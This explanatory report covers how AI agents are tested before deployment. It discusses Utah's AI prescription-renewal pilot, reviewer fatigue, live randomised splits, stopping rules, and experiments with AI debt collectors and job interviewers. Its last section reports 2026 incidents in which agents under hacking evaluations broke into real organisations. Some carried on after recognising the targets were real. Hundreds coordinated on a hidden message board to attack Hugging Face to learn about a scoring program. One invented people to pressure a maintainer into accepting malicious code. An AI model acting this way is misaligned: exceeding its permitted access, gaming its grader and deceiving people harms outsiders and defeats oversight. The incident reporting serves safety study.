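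### Approving what someone else has proposed

A physician who reads "renew" at the top of a file may look for reasons to agree. Suppose physicians working independently would object to a fraction u of the agent's renewals, but would drop a fraction d of those objections after seeing its proposal. The recorded objection rate would then be u × (1 − d). The pilot's recorded rate was 9%, so if physicians dropped a quarter of their objections, the independent rate would be 12%. If they dropped half, it would be 18%, and the independent agreement rate would be 82% instead of the recorded 91%.

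The evidence on how often people defer to AI is mixed. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, more than half of the language model's harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, although some clinicians may have reached the same conclusion on their own. The study of ear images is more encouraging, since following the AI could have changed at most 13 of its 1,300 assessments from right to wrong. Researchers could count such changes because the clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

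Utah could have used the same procedure in phase one. The physician would read the patient's answers, record a decision, and only then see what the agent proposed. The physician would still make the final decision, so the patient would be no less safe, and the state would have an independent decision for each of the first 250 patients. This is close to the blinded judging that researchers use in silent trials. It would take the physicians some extra time, which seems reasonable for 250 patients.

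TechTarget reports that physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new kidney disease, or the patient did not mention it, the physician would not know about it. The agent and the physician could then agree on a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse. Hiding the agent's proposal from the physician would not prevent this. To find such errors, a reviewer would need the patient's full medical record or a new conversation with the patient.

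Physicians can also be wrong when they object. In most of the Utah cases that went to a second physician, the second physician did not think the extra information the first had wanted was necessary. An approver who asks for a laboratory test every time would catch more errors, but patients would wait longer for drugs they need. People running a pilot should count both mistaken approvals and mistaken objections before concluding that the approver improves the agent's work.

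### Tired reviewers

An approver who distrusts the agent may still miss an error because she is tired. Phase one was a poor test of the effects of fatigue. If the pilot was still in phase one after seven months because it had not reached 250 patients, the physicians together were seeing little more than one new patient a day.

At the bank, approvers would have much more to read. If they spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 daily requests, they would need about 33 hours a day, the work of more than four people. If the agent would pay two of the ten fraudulent requests, each approver would see one bad payment in every 500 requests, or about one every two days, and would otherwise be confirming good decisions. A better agent would make the job even duller, because there would be fewer errors to find.

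The bank could measure the effect by adding fictional requests with known faults to the queue, such as a payment to the wrong account. Its software would block these payments even if the approver confirmed them. The share that approvers caught would be an estimate of c, and the bank could compare that share in the first and last hours of a shift. The test would have to include subtle faults as well as obvious ones, since an approver who spots a misplaced zero may still not notice that a fraudster has coached the customer. If the catch rate fell from 80% in the morning to 60% by evening, the share of bad payments getting through would double, from 20% to 40%.

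Asking staff for fewer approvals would also help. The bank could let routine transfers between a customer's own accounts go through and require approval only for payments to new payees. But its pilot then wouldn't measure how reliably staff check routine transfers.

### Review after the prescription has gone

In phase two of the Utah pilot, physicians would still review every renewal, but only after the agent had sent it. The Department of Commerce's reply has the review taking place "soon after", while the agreement sets no deadline. (Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which matches neither document.)

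The delay matters more for some drugs than for others. Suppose a physician reviews a 90-day renewal a week after it is issued. If the patient has missed a routine blood test, the physician can arrange one, and the week may do no harm. If the patient has just started another drug that interacts dangerously with the renewed one, she may be in hospital before anyone opens the file. Review after execution, like the bank's cancellation window, helps only if it happens before the harm.

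Phase two provides evidence that phase one can't, because it exposes patients to renewals that a physician would have stopped. The patient may already have taken the drug, so the state can observe the outcome, at least until a reviewer finds a serious mistake and steps in.

Phase three would miss most errors. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, each error has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, and about 29 errors would have to occur for there to be a 95% chance that physicians had seen at least one. With a 5% sample, it would take 59. Such sampling can detect a common fault, but a rare and serious one could harm many patients first. Reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and a smaller share of antihistamine renewals would use physicians' time better than a random sample.

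### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter bearing the names of 11 of its 14 members, the Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have side effects or have started another drug. Without that assessment, it said, the patient might stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

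The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They offered to share data with the Board and kept the power to modify or cancel the pilot.

This is a reasonable defence of phase one, if the physicians check properly. It does not answer the Board's main objection, which is to renewals without a physician, the stage the pilot is meant to reach. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

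The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a better reply two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum compares the agent with ordinary practice, where a covering doctor may approve a queue of refills with little individual review. In such cases, requiring a doctor may improve safety less than the Board supposes. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Delay can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

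The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past test results and other records also matter most in long-term illness, but the agent works mainly from dispensing data and the patient's own account. The Office decided not to require access to full medical records, partly because many people have no regular doctor. It proposed that Doctronic recommend that patients either share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patient declines.

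The pilot could have tested the Office's argument by comparing its decisions with those of ordinary clinics. The clinics could have decided on a sample of the same requests, and independent reviewers with full records could then have judged both sets of decisions. The state knows how often Doctronic's physicians agreed with the agent, but not how often ordinary clinics would have made the same mistakes. As the Office acknowledges, patients who choose an online renewal service may also differ from other patients.

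The objections changed the pilot. The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots, it recommended adding questions about bleeding, an initial 30-day limit and regular visits to a physician. It also called for recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, although the Office describes the formulary as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Public Citizen (2026) also supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

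HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state had removed two drugs from Doctronic's list by November. It also describes a newer Utah pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review the app's prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 weekly afterward, and at least 10% each month from then on. Nolla met the Board before launch, and a physician chosen by the Board oversees the reviews. This improves on having only the company's own doctors judge its product, but the thresholds are lower. Even if reviewers find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin but would be alarming for a blood thinner.

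Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another newcomer, August AI, whose agent will also renew existing prescriptions. At first, people will review the renewals before they go out, and later they will review them afterward. HealthDay adds that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Officials can examine the evidence at that point, but they still need to decide beforehand what evidence would be sufficient.

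### Who answers for an injury

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the arrangements. According to TechTarget, she objected that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if an error injures a patient. She also warned that a company may change its product substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A Stanford summary of the paper adds that there were no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun a third-party evaluation. Its slides list Mello among its healthcare advisers.

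The agreement does not waive or change any legal remedy, and it expressly leaves users and third parties, including injured patients, free to seek compensation from Doctronic. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its agent authorise renewals, provided the company keeps to the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal was being the named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

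The uncertainty came largely from Doctronic's terms of service. The Office found that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the price Becker's Hospital Review reports, the cap would exceed $200 only for a patient with more than 50 renewals in six months. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals under the pilot. The state's later slides list updated liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

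Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but this would be of limited use to a patient if the company could avoid liability. Separately, the agreement requires Doctronic to indemnify the Office and the licensing division against claims and losses arising from the pilot. It does not indemnify patients, so an injured patient would have to bring a claim against the company.

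## Live comparisons with human workers

The Utah pilot has no comparison group of patients at ordinary clinics. A live split provides a comparison group by randomly assigning each case to the agent or a person.

Suppose the bank runs a live split for ten days, randomly assigning each of its 10,000 requests to staff or the agent with equal probability. In the shadow run, staff refused 300 requests that the agent would have paid, and nobody could tell how many were fraudulent. In the live split, about 150 such requests go to the agent, which pays them, and fraud reports then show which were fraudulent.

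The bank still doesn't learn whether a refused request was fraudulent, but it can now compare the agent with the staff without knowing. Suppose the agent pays 20 fraudsters and the staff pay 35. Because requests were assigned at random, the agent and the staff received about the same number of fraudulent ones, so the agent must have stopped about 15 more. If both refused the same number of requests overall, the agent also refused about 15 fewer honest customers.

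### How many people a live split harms

The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of cases in which staff cause harm and p₂ is the agent's share. The value of z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the testers will accept when p₁ and p₂ are equal, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting the difference if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

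To detect a rise in harm from 1% to 2%, the bank needs 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 2,300 cases per group. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 23,500. The agent harms one extra person per 100 cases in the first test and one per 1,000 in the second, so in either test it harms about 23 more people than staff would have.

The number hardly changes because the test's ability to detect a difference depends on how many people are harmed. In both tests, staff harm about 23 people and the agent about 47. Chance makes a count vary by roughly its square root, so the difference between the two counts varies by about √(23 + 47) ≈ 8.4. The gap of 23 is 2.8 times that, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. If the harm is ten times rarer, the bank needs ten times as many cases to reach the same counts.

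The algebra gives the same result. When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1. If the agent's rate is r times the staff's, the number of extra people harmed is

n × (p₂ − p₁) ≈ 7.85 × (r + 1) / (r − 1)

The staff's own rate has cancelled out, so only the ratio matters. The table assumes that staff harm one person in 1,000.

| Agent's harm rate | Cases per group | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,400 | 39 |
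| 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 23 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 7,800 | 16 |

Testing for a rarer harm therefore takes longer but is no safer. At 1,000 requests a day, the bank could detect a doubling from 1% in less than five days, but it would need 47 days to detect a doubling from 0.1%. The extra harm occurs only if the agent is worse than the staff, and a better agent prevents harm during the trial, but the bank doesn't know beforehand which it has. A bank might accept 23 late payments to find out, while a health department could hardly accept 23 deaths from bleeding.

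Giving the agent a smaller share of requests reduces the harm slightly. If an agent that doubles a harm rate of 0.1% handles one request in ten, it harms about 17 extra people instead of about 23, but the trial takes 166 days.

### AI debt collectors in China

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a live experiment in which a Chinese online lender compared AI with human callers in collecting missed payments. Each month, the lender randomly selects 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who are late for the second time. In half of these cases, an AI makes the calls from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people take over on the sixth. In the other half, people make all the calls. The experiment covered 147,424 cases.

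The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, giving slightly less weight to money that arrived later.

| Days past due | AI first, then people | People throughout | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

Human callers recovered most of the shortfall within a few days, but a small part of it lasted the whole year. Borrowers in the AI group also missed more of their later payments. Among borrowers with another monthly payment to make, 62.7% of the AI group were late with the next one, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people.

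A second comparison shows what happens when people do not take over. The lender leaves debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal to the AI, while people take over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below the limit with debts just above it, which should otherwise be similar. The AI's shortfall reached about 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 after a year.

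The lender bore part of the cost, a lasting shortfall of about 10 yuan ($1.50) per borrower in the randomised cases, on an average overdue amount of 1,523 yuan. Borrowers who paid later because the AI had called them owed late fees of 0.1% a day on top of interest. Total late charges were small for most late borrowers, averaging 0.7% of the overdue amount, but a few paid 10% to 30%. After 90 days, the lender reports a borrower to credit agencies, which can make it harder to borrow elsewhere. The AI group was still behind on day 90, so presumably a few more of its members were reported.

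But repayment measures the lender's success, which may not be good for anyone else. Callers could also ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, who owed nothing. Until April 2022, human callers did this much more than the AI by day four. The lender then barred both from calling these contacts before day five, and the AI's shortfall in repayment through day four fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Human callers had probably gained some of their advantage by putting pressure on these contacts.

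It is less clear why a few days of AI calls had a lasting effect. To see whether any weak start does the same, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced employee. These borrowers also paid less at first but soon caught up. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence that contact by an AI does a particular kind of damage, but they concede that both kinds of human call still worked much better than the AI's.

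The evidence is weaker than that, because the weekend shortfall never exceeded 1.7 points. A lasting effect in the same proportion as the AI's would be about 0.1 points, too small for the study to detect. The later missed payments are also ambiguous, because the lender normally keeps each borrower in the same group, so someone who fell behind again would usually have heard from the AI again. Only the next payment after the experiment clearly shows the effect of the first round of calls.

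Little can be inferred about current agents from the AI's performance, because it worked from scripts in 2021 and 2022, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. It also called less often than people did, although the researchers estimate that its longer gaps between calls explain only 1.7 points of the 8.8-point difference on the first day. The design is still instructive, because the lender would have missed the lasting effects if it had ended the comparison on day ten.

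### AI job interviewers in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a newer kind of AI and found the opposite result. Their partner, the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions, hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 applicants and human recruiters 13,557, while the remaining 13,396 could choose. (These are the numbers assigned. Some applicants never completed an interview.)

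The AI told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Afterward, applicants took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Those assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. When asked to predict the results, 36% of the company's recruiters thought the AI would lead to fewer offers and 15% thought it would lead to more.

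More offers alone would be weak evidence that the AI interviews better, because recruiters knew which interviews it had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores. They may have been more generous to people they had not met. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards, one would expect both rates to be lower. The 2026 version by Jabarian and Henkel also reports that the workers hired were no less productive.

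The agent's failures mostly affected applicants. The AI had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Some of these people might have received an offer from a human interviewer, and they did not benefit from the higher average offer rate. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

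However, 78% of those given a choice chose the AI, and applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination less often (3.3% versus 6.0%). The discrimination figures come from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed.

Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, though the company had no role in the analysis. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes the experiment as unusually direct evidence about outcomes. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian suggests that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

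### Agents that decide alone

Neither experiment tests an agent like the bank's. The debt collector acted alone on the telephone but made no irreversible decision, and the interviewer gathered information for somebody else's decision. A trial registered as *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* comes closer in that it tests decisions. A collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers according to who would decide which calls to make. The same team of people made the calls in both groups, so any difference in repayment must come from the decisions rather than the callers' voices or manners.

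Published live splits in which a current agent takes irreversible actions by itself appear to be very rare. The closest from 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, reports an August 2024 experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly selected customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while other workers handled all their own chats. The result therefore reflects the agent and its supervisor together, as in an approval pilot, and isn't a close precedent for a bank that wants to let its agent pay strangers unsupervised.

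### Canary releases and caps

The bank can limit the damage by starting with a canary release. Suppose the agent receives ten randomly chosen requests a day for 30 days. If it causes no harm in those 300 cases, the bank can use the rule of three to put the agent's harm rate below 1%. The bank then raises the number to 100 requests a day. Even if the harm rate were 1%, the agent would harm one person a day. After another 30 days without harm, or 3,000 cases, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, so the agent could handle all 1,000 daily requests and harm at most one person a day.

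This schedule protects the bank from a very bad agent, but it won't show whether the agent is slightly worse than the staff. It also assumes the agent stays the same throughout.

A cap on amounts limits losses more directly. If the agent may handle ten payments a day of no more than £500 each, the bank cannot lose more than £5,000 a day, even if every payee is a fraudster. But the test then covers only small payments. In the Chinese experiment, the AI's early shortfall was generally larger for larger debts, so results from the smallest ones would have been too favourable to the AI. At the bank, a fraudster seeking £20,000 may also behave quite differently from one seeking £200.

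### Stopping rules

The bank will want to end a live trial early if the agent does badly, so it must check the results as they arrive. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the bank checks once. If it checks ten times at evenly spaced points and stops whenever the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of stopping an agent that performs no differently from the staff. Lonkar therefore calls for methods that stay valid under repeated checks, or for fixed limits, such as stopping after the first payment to an account the customer did not name. He cites two families of such methods: those that divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among planned checks, and those that give confidence intervals that remain valid however often anyone checks.

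A simple rule of the second kind works for two groups of equal size. The bank starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 4/3 whenever the agent harms someone and by 2/3 whenever the staff do, and ends the trial if the score reaches 20.

The multipliers compare an agent that is twice as harmful as the staff, whose group would have two-thirds of all harms, with one that is equally harmful, whose group would have half. Each harm in the agent's group therefore multiplies the score by 4/3 (two-thirds divided by one-half), and each harm in the staff's group multiplies it by 2/3 (one-third divided by one-half). If the agent is no worse than the staff, the score does not tend to rise, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the bank can check after every harm. If the agent caused the first 11 harms, the trial would end, because the score would be (4/3)¹¹, or about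 24.

The next table shows how many people this could protect, again assuming that staff harm one person in 1,000. The last column gives approximate averages for a trial with no limit on its length.

| Agent's harm rate | Extra people harmed in a fixed trial of 23,500 per group | Extra people harmed with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 23 | 18 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 211 | 11 |

The rule saves few people when the agent is twice as bad and about 200 when it is ten times as bad. But it sometimes takes longer than the fixed trial to catch a moderately bad agent. The bank would also have to set a maximum length, because the score may never reach 20 if the agent is as good as the staff.

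### Non-inferiority margins

Failing to find a difference does not show that the agent is as safe as the staff. If the staff cause harm in one of every 1,000 requests and the agent does so twice as often, a trial with 500 requests in each group will usually record no more than one harm in either group. The bank would then find no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake. Before the trial, the bank sets a margin for how much worse the agent may be, and it adopts the agent only if the data rule out a larger difference. Suppose both harm rates are really 0.1% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points. For 80% power, the bank needs about 15,700 cases per group. Halving the margin quadruples that number to about 62,700.

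The bank cannot determine the right margin from statistics. At 1,000 requests a day, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would allow one extra harm a day, or 365 a year. That is far more than the 23 people the trial might harm, so a cautious trial with a generous margin would protect customers poorly.

Lonkar requires a new version of an agent to be better by a worthwhile amount on at least one main measure, and non-inferior on every measure the organisation wants to protect. The bank might demand fewer fraudulent payments, with margins for how much honest refusals and delay can worsen. A good average could not make up for breaking a mandatory rule, such as a limit on what the agent may access. If the results are inconclusive, the organisation keeps the existing arrangement and may collect more data only if it planned to or its method allows it.

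After a failed trial, developers will probably adjust the agent and try again. If the bank tests ten versions that are no better than the staff, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Lonkar's solution is to divide a single 5% chance of a lucky pass among all the versions, with a smaller share for each new one. If only one measure is tested, the first version gets about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. Each version also needs to be tested on fresh cases.

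He also compares protected measures with a fixed reference rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, ten versions in a row could each be 0.05 points worse than the last, for a total decline of half a point, without any of them failing.

All this depends on counting the harms correctly. In Lonkar's simulation, harmful versions lowered the true score by 0.10, but an over-generous evaluator added 0.25, making them look like improvements. A rule that relied on the evaluator accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a rule that first checked the evaluator against a more reliable procedure accepted none. The bank could face the same problem if it asks a language model to decide which complaints were the agent's fault.

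### Randomising only the disagreements

Randomly assigning every live request to either the agent or the staff wastes most of the cases, because the two would usually do the same thing. The bank can avoid this by having both decide every request and randomly choosing whose decision to carry out only when they disagree.

A live comparison doesn't need to randomise all the disagreements. The worst-case range of −60 to +240 fraudulent payments was so wide only because the outcomes were unknown for the 300 requests that staff refused and the agent would have paid.

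Suppose the bank repeats the ten-day run with the same counts, but pays 100 of the 300 disputed refusals, chosen at random, and ten prove fraudulent. The best estimate of the fraud rate among such requests is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.9% to 17.6%, or between 15 and 53 frauds among the 300 requests. Subtracting the 60 frauds that the agent would have stopped gives a range from −45 to −7. The agent would therefore make fewer fraudulent payments than the staff, but the bank had to make ten fraudulent payments to find this out.

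The full live split from the start of the example gives a less precise estimate. The agent paid 20 fraudsters and the staff paid 35, in about 5,000 requests each. Scaled to 10,000 requests, the difference is −30, with a range from about −59 to −1. The range is wider partly because it reflects chance differences in frauds that both the agent and the staff would have paid.

The live split would have had one advantage: a good agent handling half the requests would have stopped about 30 frauds that staff would have paid, and that staff would still have paid in the smaller test. But nobody knows at the start whether the agent is good. In the live split, the agent would also have refused about 120 honest customers whom staff would have paid. If all the disputed refusals had been fraudulent, 100 fraudsters would have received money in the smaller test and about 150 in the live split.

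The 100 requests must be a random sample. If staff pick the ones that look least suspicious, the measured fraud rate will be too low. The bank may give some requests a higher chance of selection than others, for example by paying a random half of those under £500 and a random tenth of the rest, as long as it records the chances and weights the results accordingly. Reweighting works much better here than on old records, because the bank sets the probabilities itself and does not have to estimate them.

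Staff may reasonably insist on excluding some requests, such as a transfer to an account that the police have linked to fraud, and this can change the answer. Suppose staff veto 30 of the 300 requests, all of them fraudulent, and the bank pays 100 of the other 270 with the same result as before. The 270 would contain between 13 and 48 frauds. Adding the 30 vetoed requests brings the total to between 43 and 78, and the range becomes −17 to +18. The bank could no longer say which is better, though it could still consider an agent that automatically refuses the kinds of request that staff vetoed.

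This design has two drawbacks that a live split does not. Staff must still decide every request, so the bank saves no labour during the test. They must also decide before they see the agent's choice and without knowing whether the bank will override them. Otherwise, they may start refusing more freely. If the agent acts in several steps, the draw would have to take place at the first step where the agent and the staff member differ, and whichever is drawn would handle the rest of the case. If the agent were drawn and asked the customer a question, the bank would see the answer, which replay could not show.

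### When one group affects the other

A live split assumes that what happens to one case does not depend on who handles the others. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "interference", and it is easy to cause at a payments desk.

Suppose fraudsters have coached ten customers into requesting transfers that staff would refuse and the agent would pay. If the bank assigns each request to staff or the agent at random, with equal odds, the agent receives about five and pays them. Staff refuse the rest, but those customers try again until they reach the agent, which pays them too. The trial records ten frauds in the agent's group and none in the staff's. Doubling that to represent all requests gives 20, although an agent handling every request would have paid only ten. Interference can also hide a difference between the groups. If the bank blocks every payee that the agent reports as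 suspicious, the agent's warnings also prevent fraud in the staff's group.

Choi and colleagues observed interference between two stages of the same work. The lender upgraded its AI several times and randomly assigned cases to old and new versions. The amount collected by day five rose by 3.0 percentage points from the first version in the study to the fourth. But the better AI left harder cases for the people who took over on day six, and they collected about 1.9 points less that day. The remaining gain of 1.2 points was no longer statistically significant. Anyone judging the upgrade by the AI's results alone would have credited it with money that people would have collected a day later, and might have blamed the staff for getting worse.

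The same problem can arise in hiring when jobs are limited. If PSG had been filling a fixed number of jobs, each extra offer to an applicant from the AI group would have left one fewer for the others, and the gap between the groups would have exaggerated what the company could gain by using the AI for everyone. This is less of a worry because, according to Jabarian and Henkel, recruiters judged each applicant against a quality threshold and client companies had a continuous demand for workers.

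The usual remedy is to randomise larger units. If the bank randomises by customer instead of by request, a customer who tries again gets the same decision-maker. Alibaba randomised by worker, which makes sense when supervising the agent may affect how a worker handles other chats.

Larger units give less information for the same number of cases, because cases within a unit resemble each other. The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of cases per unit and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same unit. The Alibaba study had 680,676 chats from 647 workers, or about 1,052 per worker. If ρ were only 0.01, these chats would give about as much information as 59,000 independent ones.

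Workload could still cause interference even if the bank assigned customers. If the agent takes half the requests and the number of staff stays the same, each employee has twice as long for each decision and may make fewer mistakes. The bank would then be comparing the agent with staff who are less busy than usual. To keep the comparison fair, the bank could give staff other work for half the day.

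### Harm that appears after the trial

Some harm appears only after a trial ends. If customers need at least five days to notice and report a fraud, then by the end of a ten-day trial the bank can have received reports only about payments from the first five days. The same delay affects a stopping rule, because an agent that handles 500 requests a day will have decided another 2,500 by the time the first report arrives. The bank should increase the agent's share of requests slowly enough for reports to arrive between increases, and compare the groups only on requests old enough to have produced a report.

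Other harm affects outcomes that nobody planned to measure. The Chinese lender's AI was supposed to collect one late payment, but its calls seem to have made borrowers less reliable with the next one. An honest customer whose payment the bank's agent refuses may complain that day or close the account three months later. Jabarian and Henkel tracked worker retention for a month, which is short even for an industry with high turnover.

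To detect late harm, testers need to keep the comparison going. Alibaba's experiment lasted 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all its workers the next day, which left no group of workers without the agent for comparison. The bank could follow the original two groups for a year and continue to assign a small random share of new customers to staff. The Chinese lender similarly sets aside a random 10% of cases each month. However, if the agent is better, customers in the comparison group get worse decisions for as long as the comparison lasts.

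## Tests that reached people outside the experiment

The borrowers, job applicants and patients described so far were dealing with the organisation that ran the test. But in 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing and did not know about it. Most of the testers believed their agents had no internet connection and so, as in a replay, could not affect anything outside the test.

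These tests measured hacking ability, which developers want to know before releasing a model. The agent usually has to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag, in a fictional company's network. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to attack anything.

### An open connection nobody knew about

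Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The break-ins happened in or through test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The agents were told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither had noticed.

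In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the agent failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In the second case, an agent published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the agent hadn't known existed. In the third, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

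The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them only because a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. By then, at least twelve weeks had passed since the earliest incident, in April.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI's agents broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google about the issue in late July, and that Google was the last to disclose it.

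Accounts of the cause differ. A source told Axios that the environments had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. He has disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Without those details, other testers cannot tell whether they need clearer agreements with their vendors or better checks of their equipment.

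### A closed connection that agents opened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without direct internet access and meant to keep the agents apart from one another. But on 8 July, agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the software around them. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

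The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, one to relay their activity and another to store data. The account holders' only connection with the test was that their credentials were exposed online.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the attack grew. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents already knew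 how to produce the flags, but believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They hoped to learn more about the scoring program from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told Hugging Face that day.

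OpenAI had earlier evidence that its isolation was failing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI repaired the affected service. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again a day later.

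### A connection left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it.

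AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, where much of this happened, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

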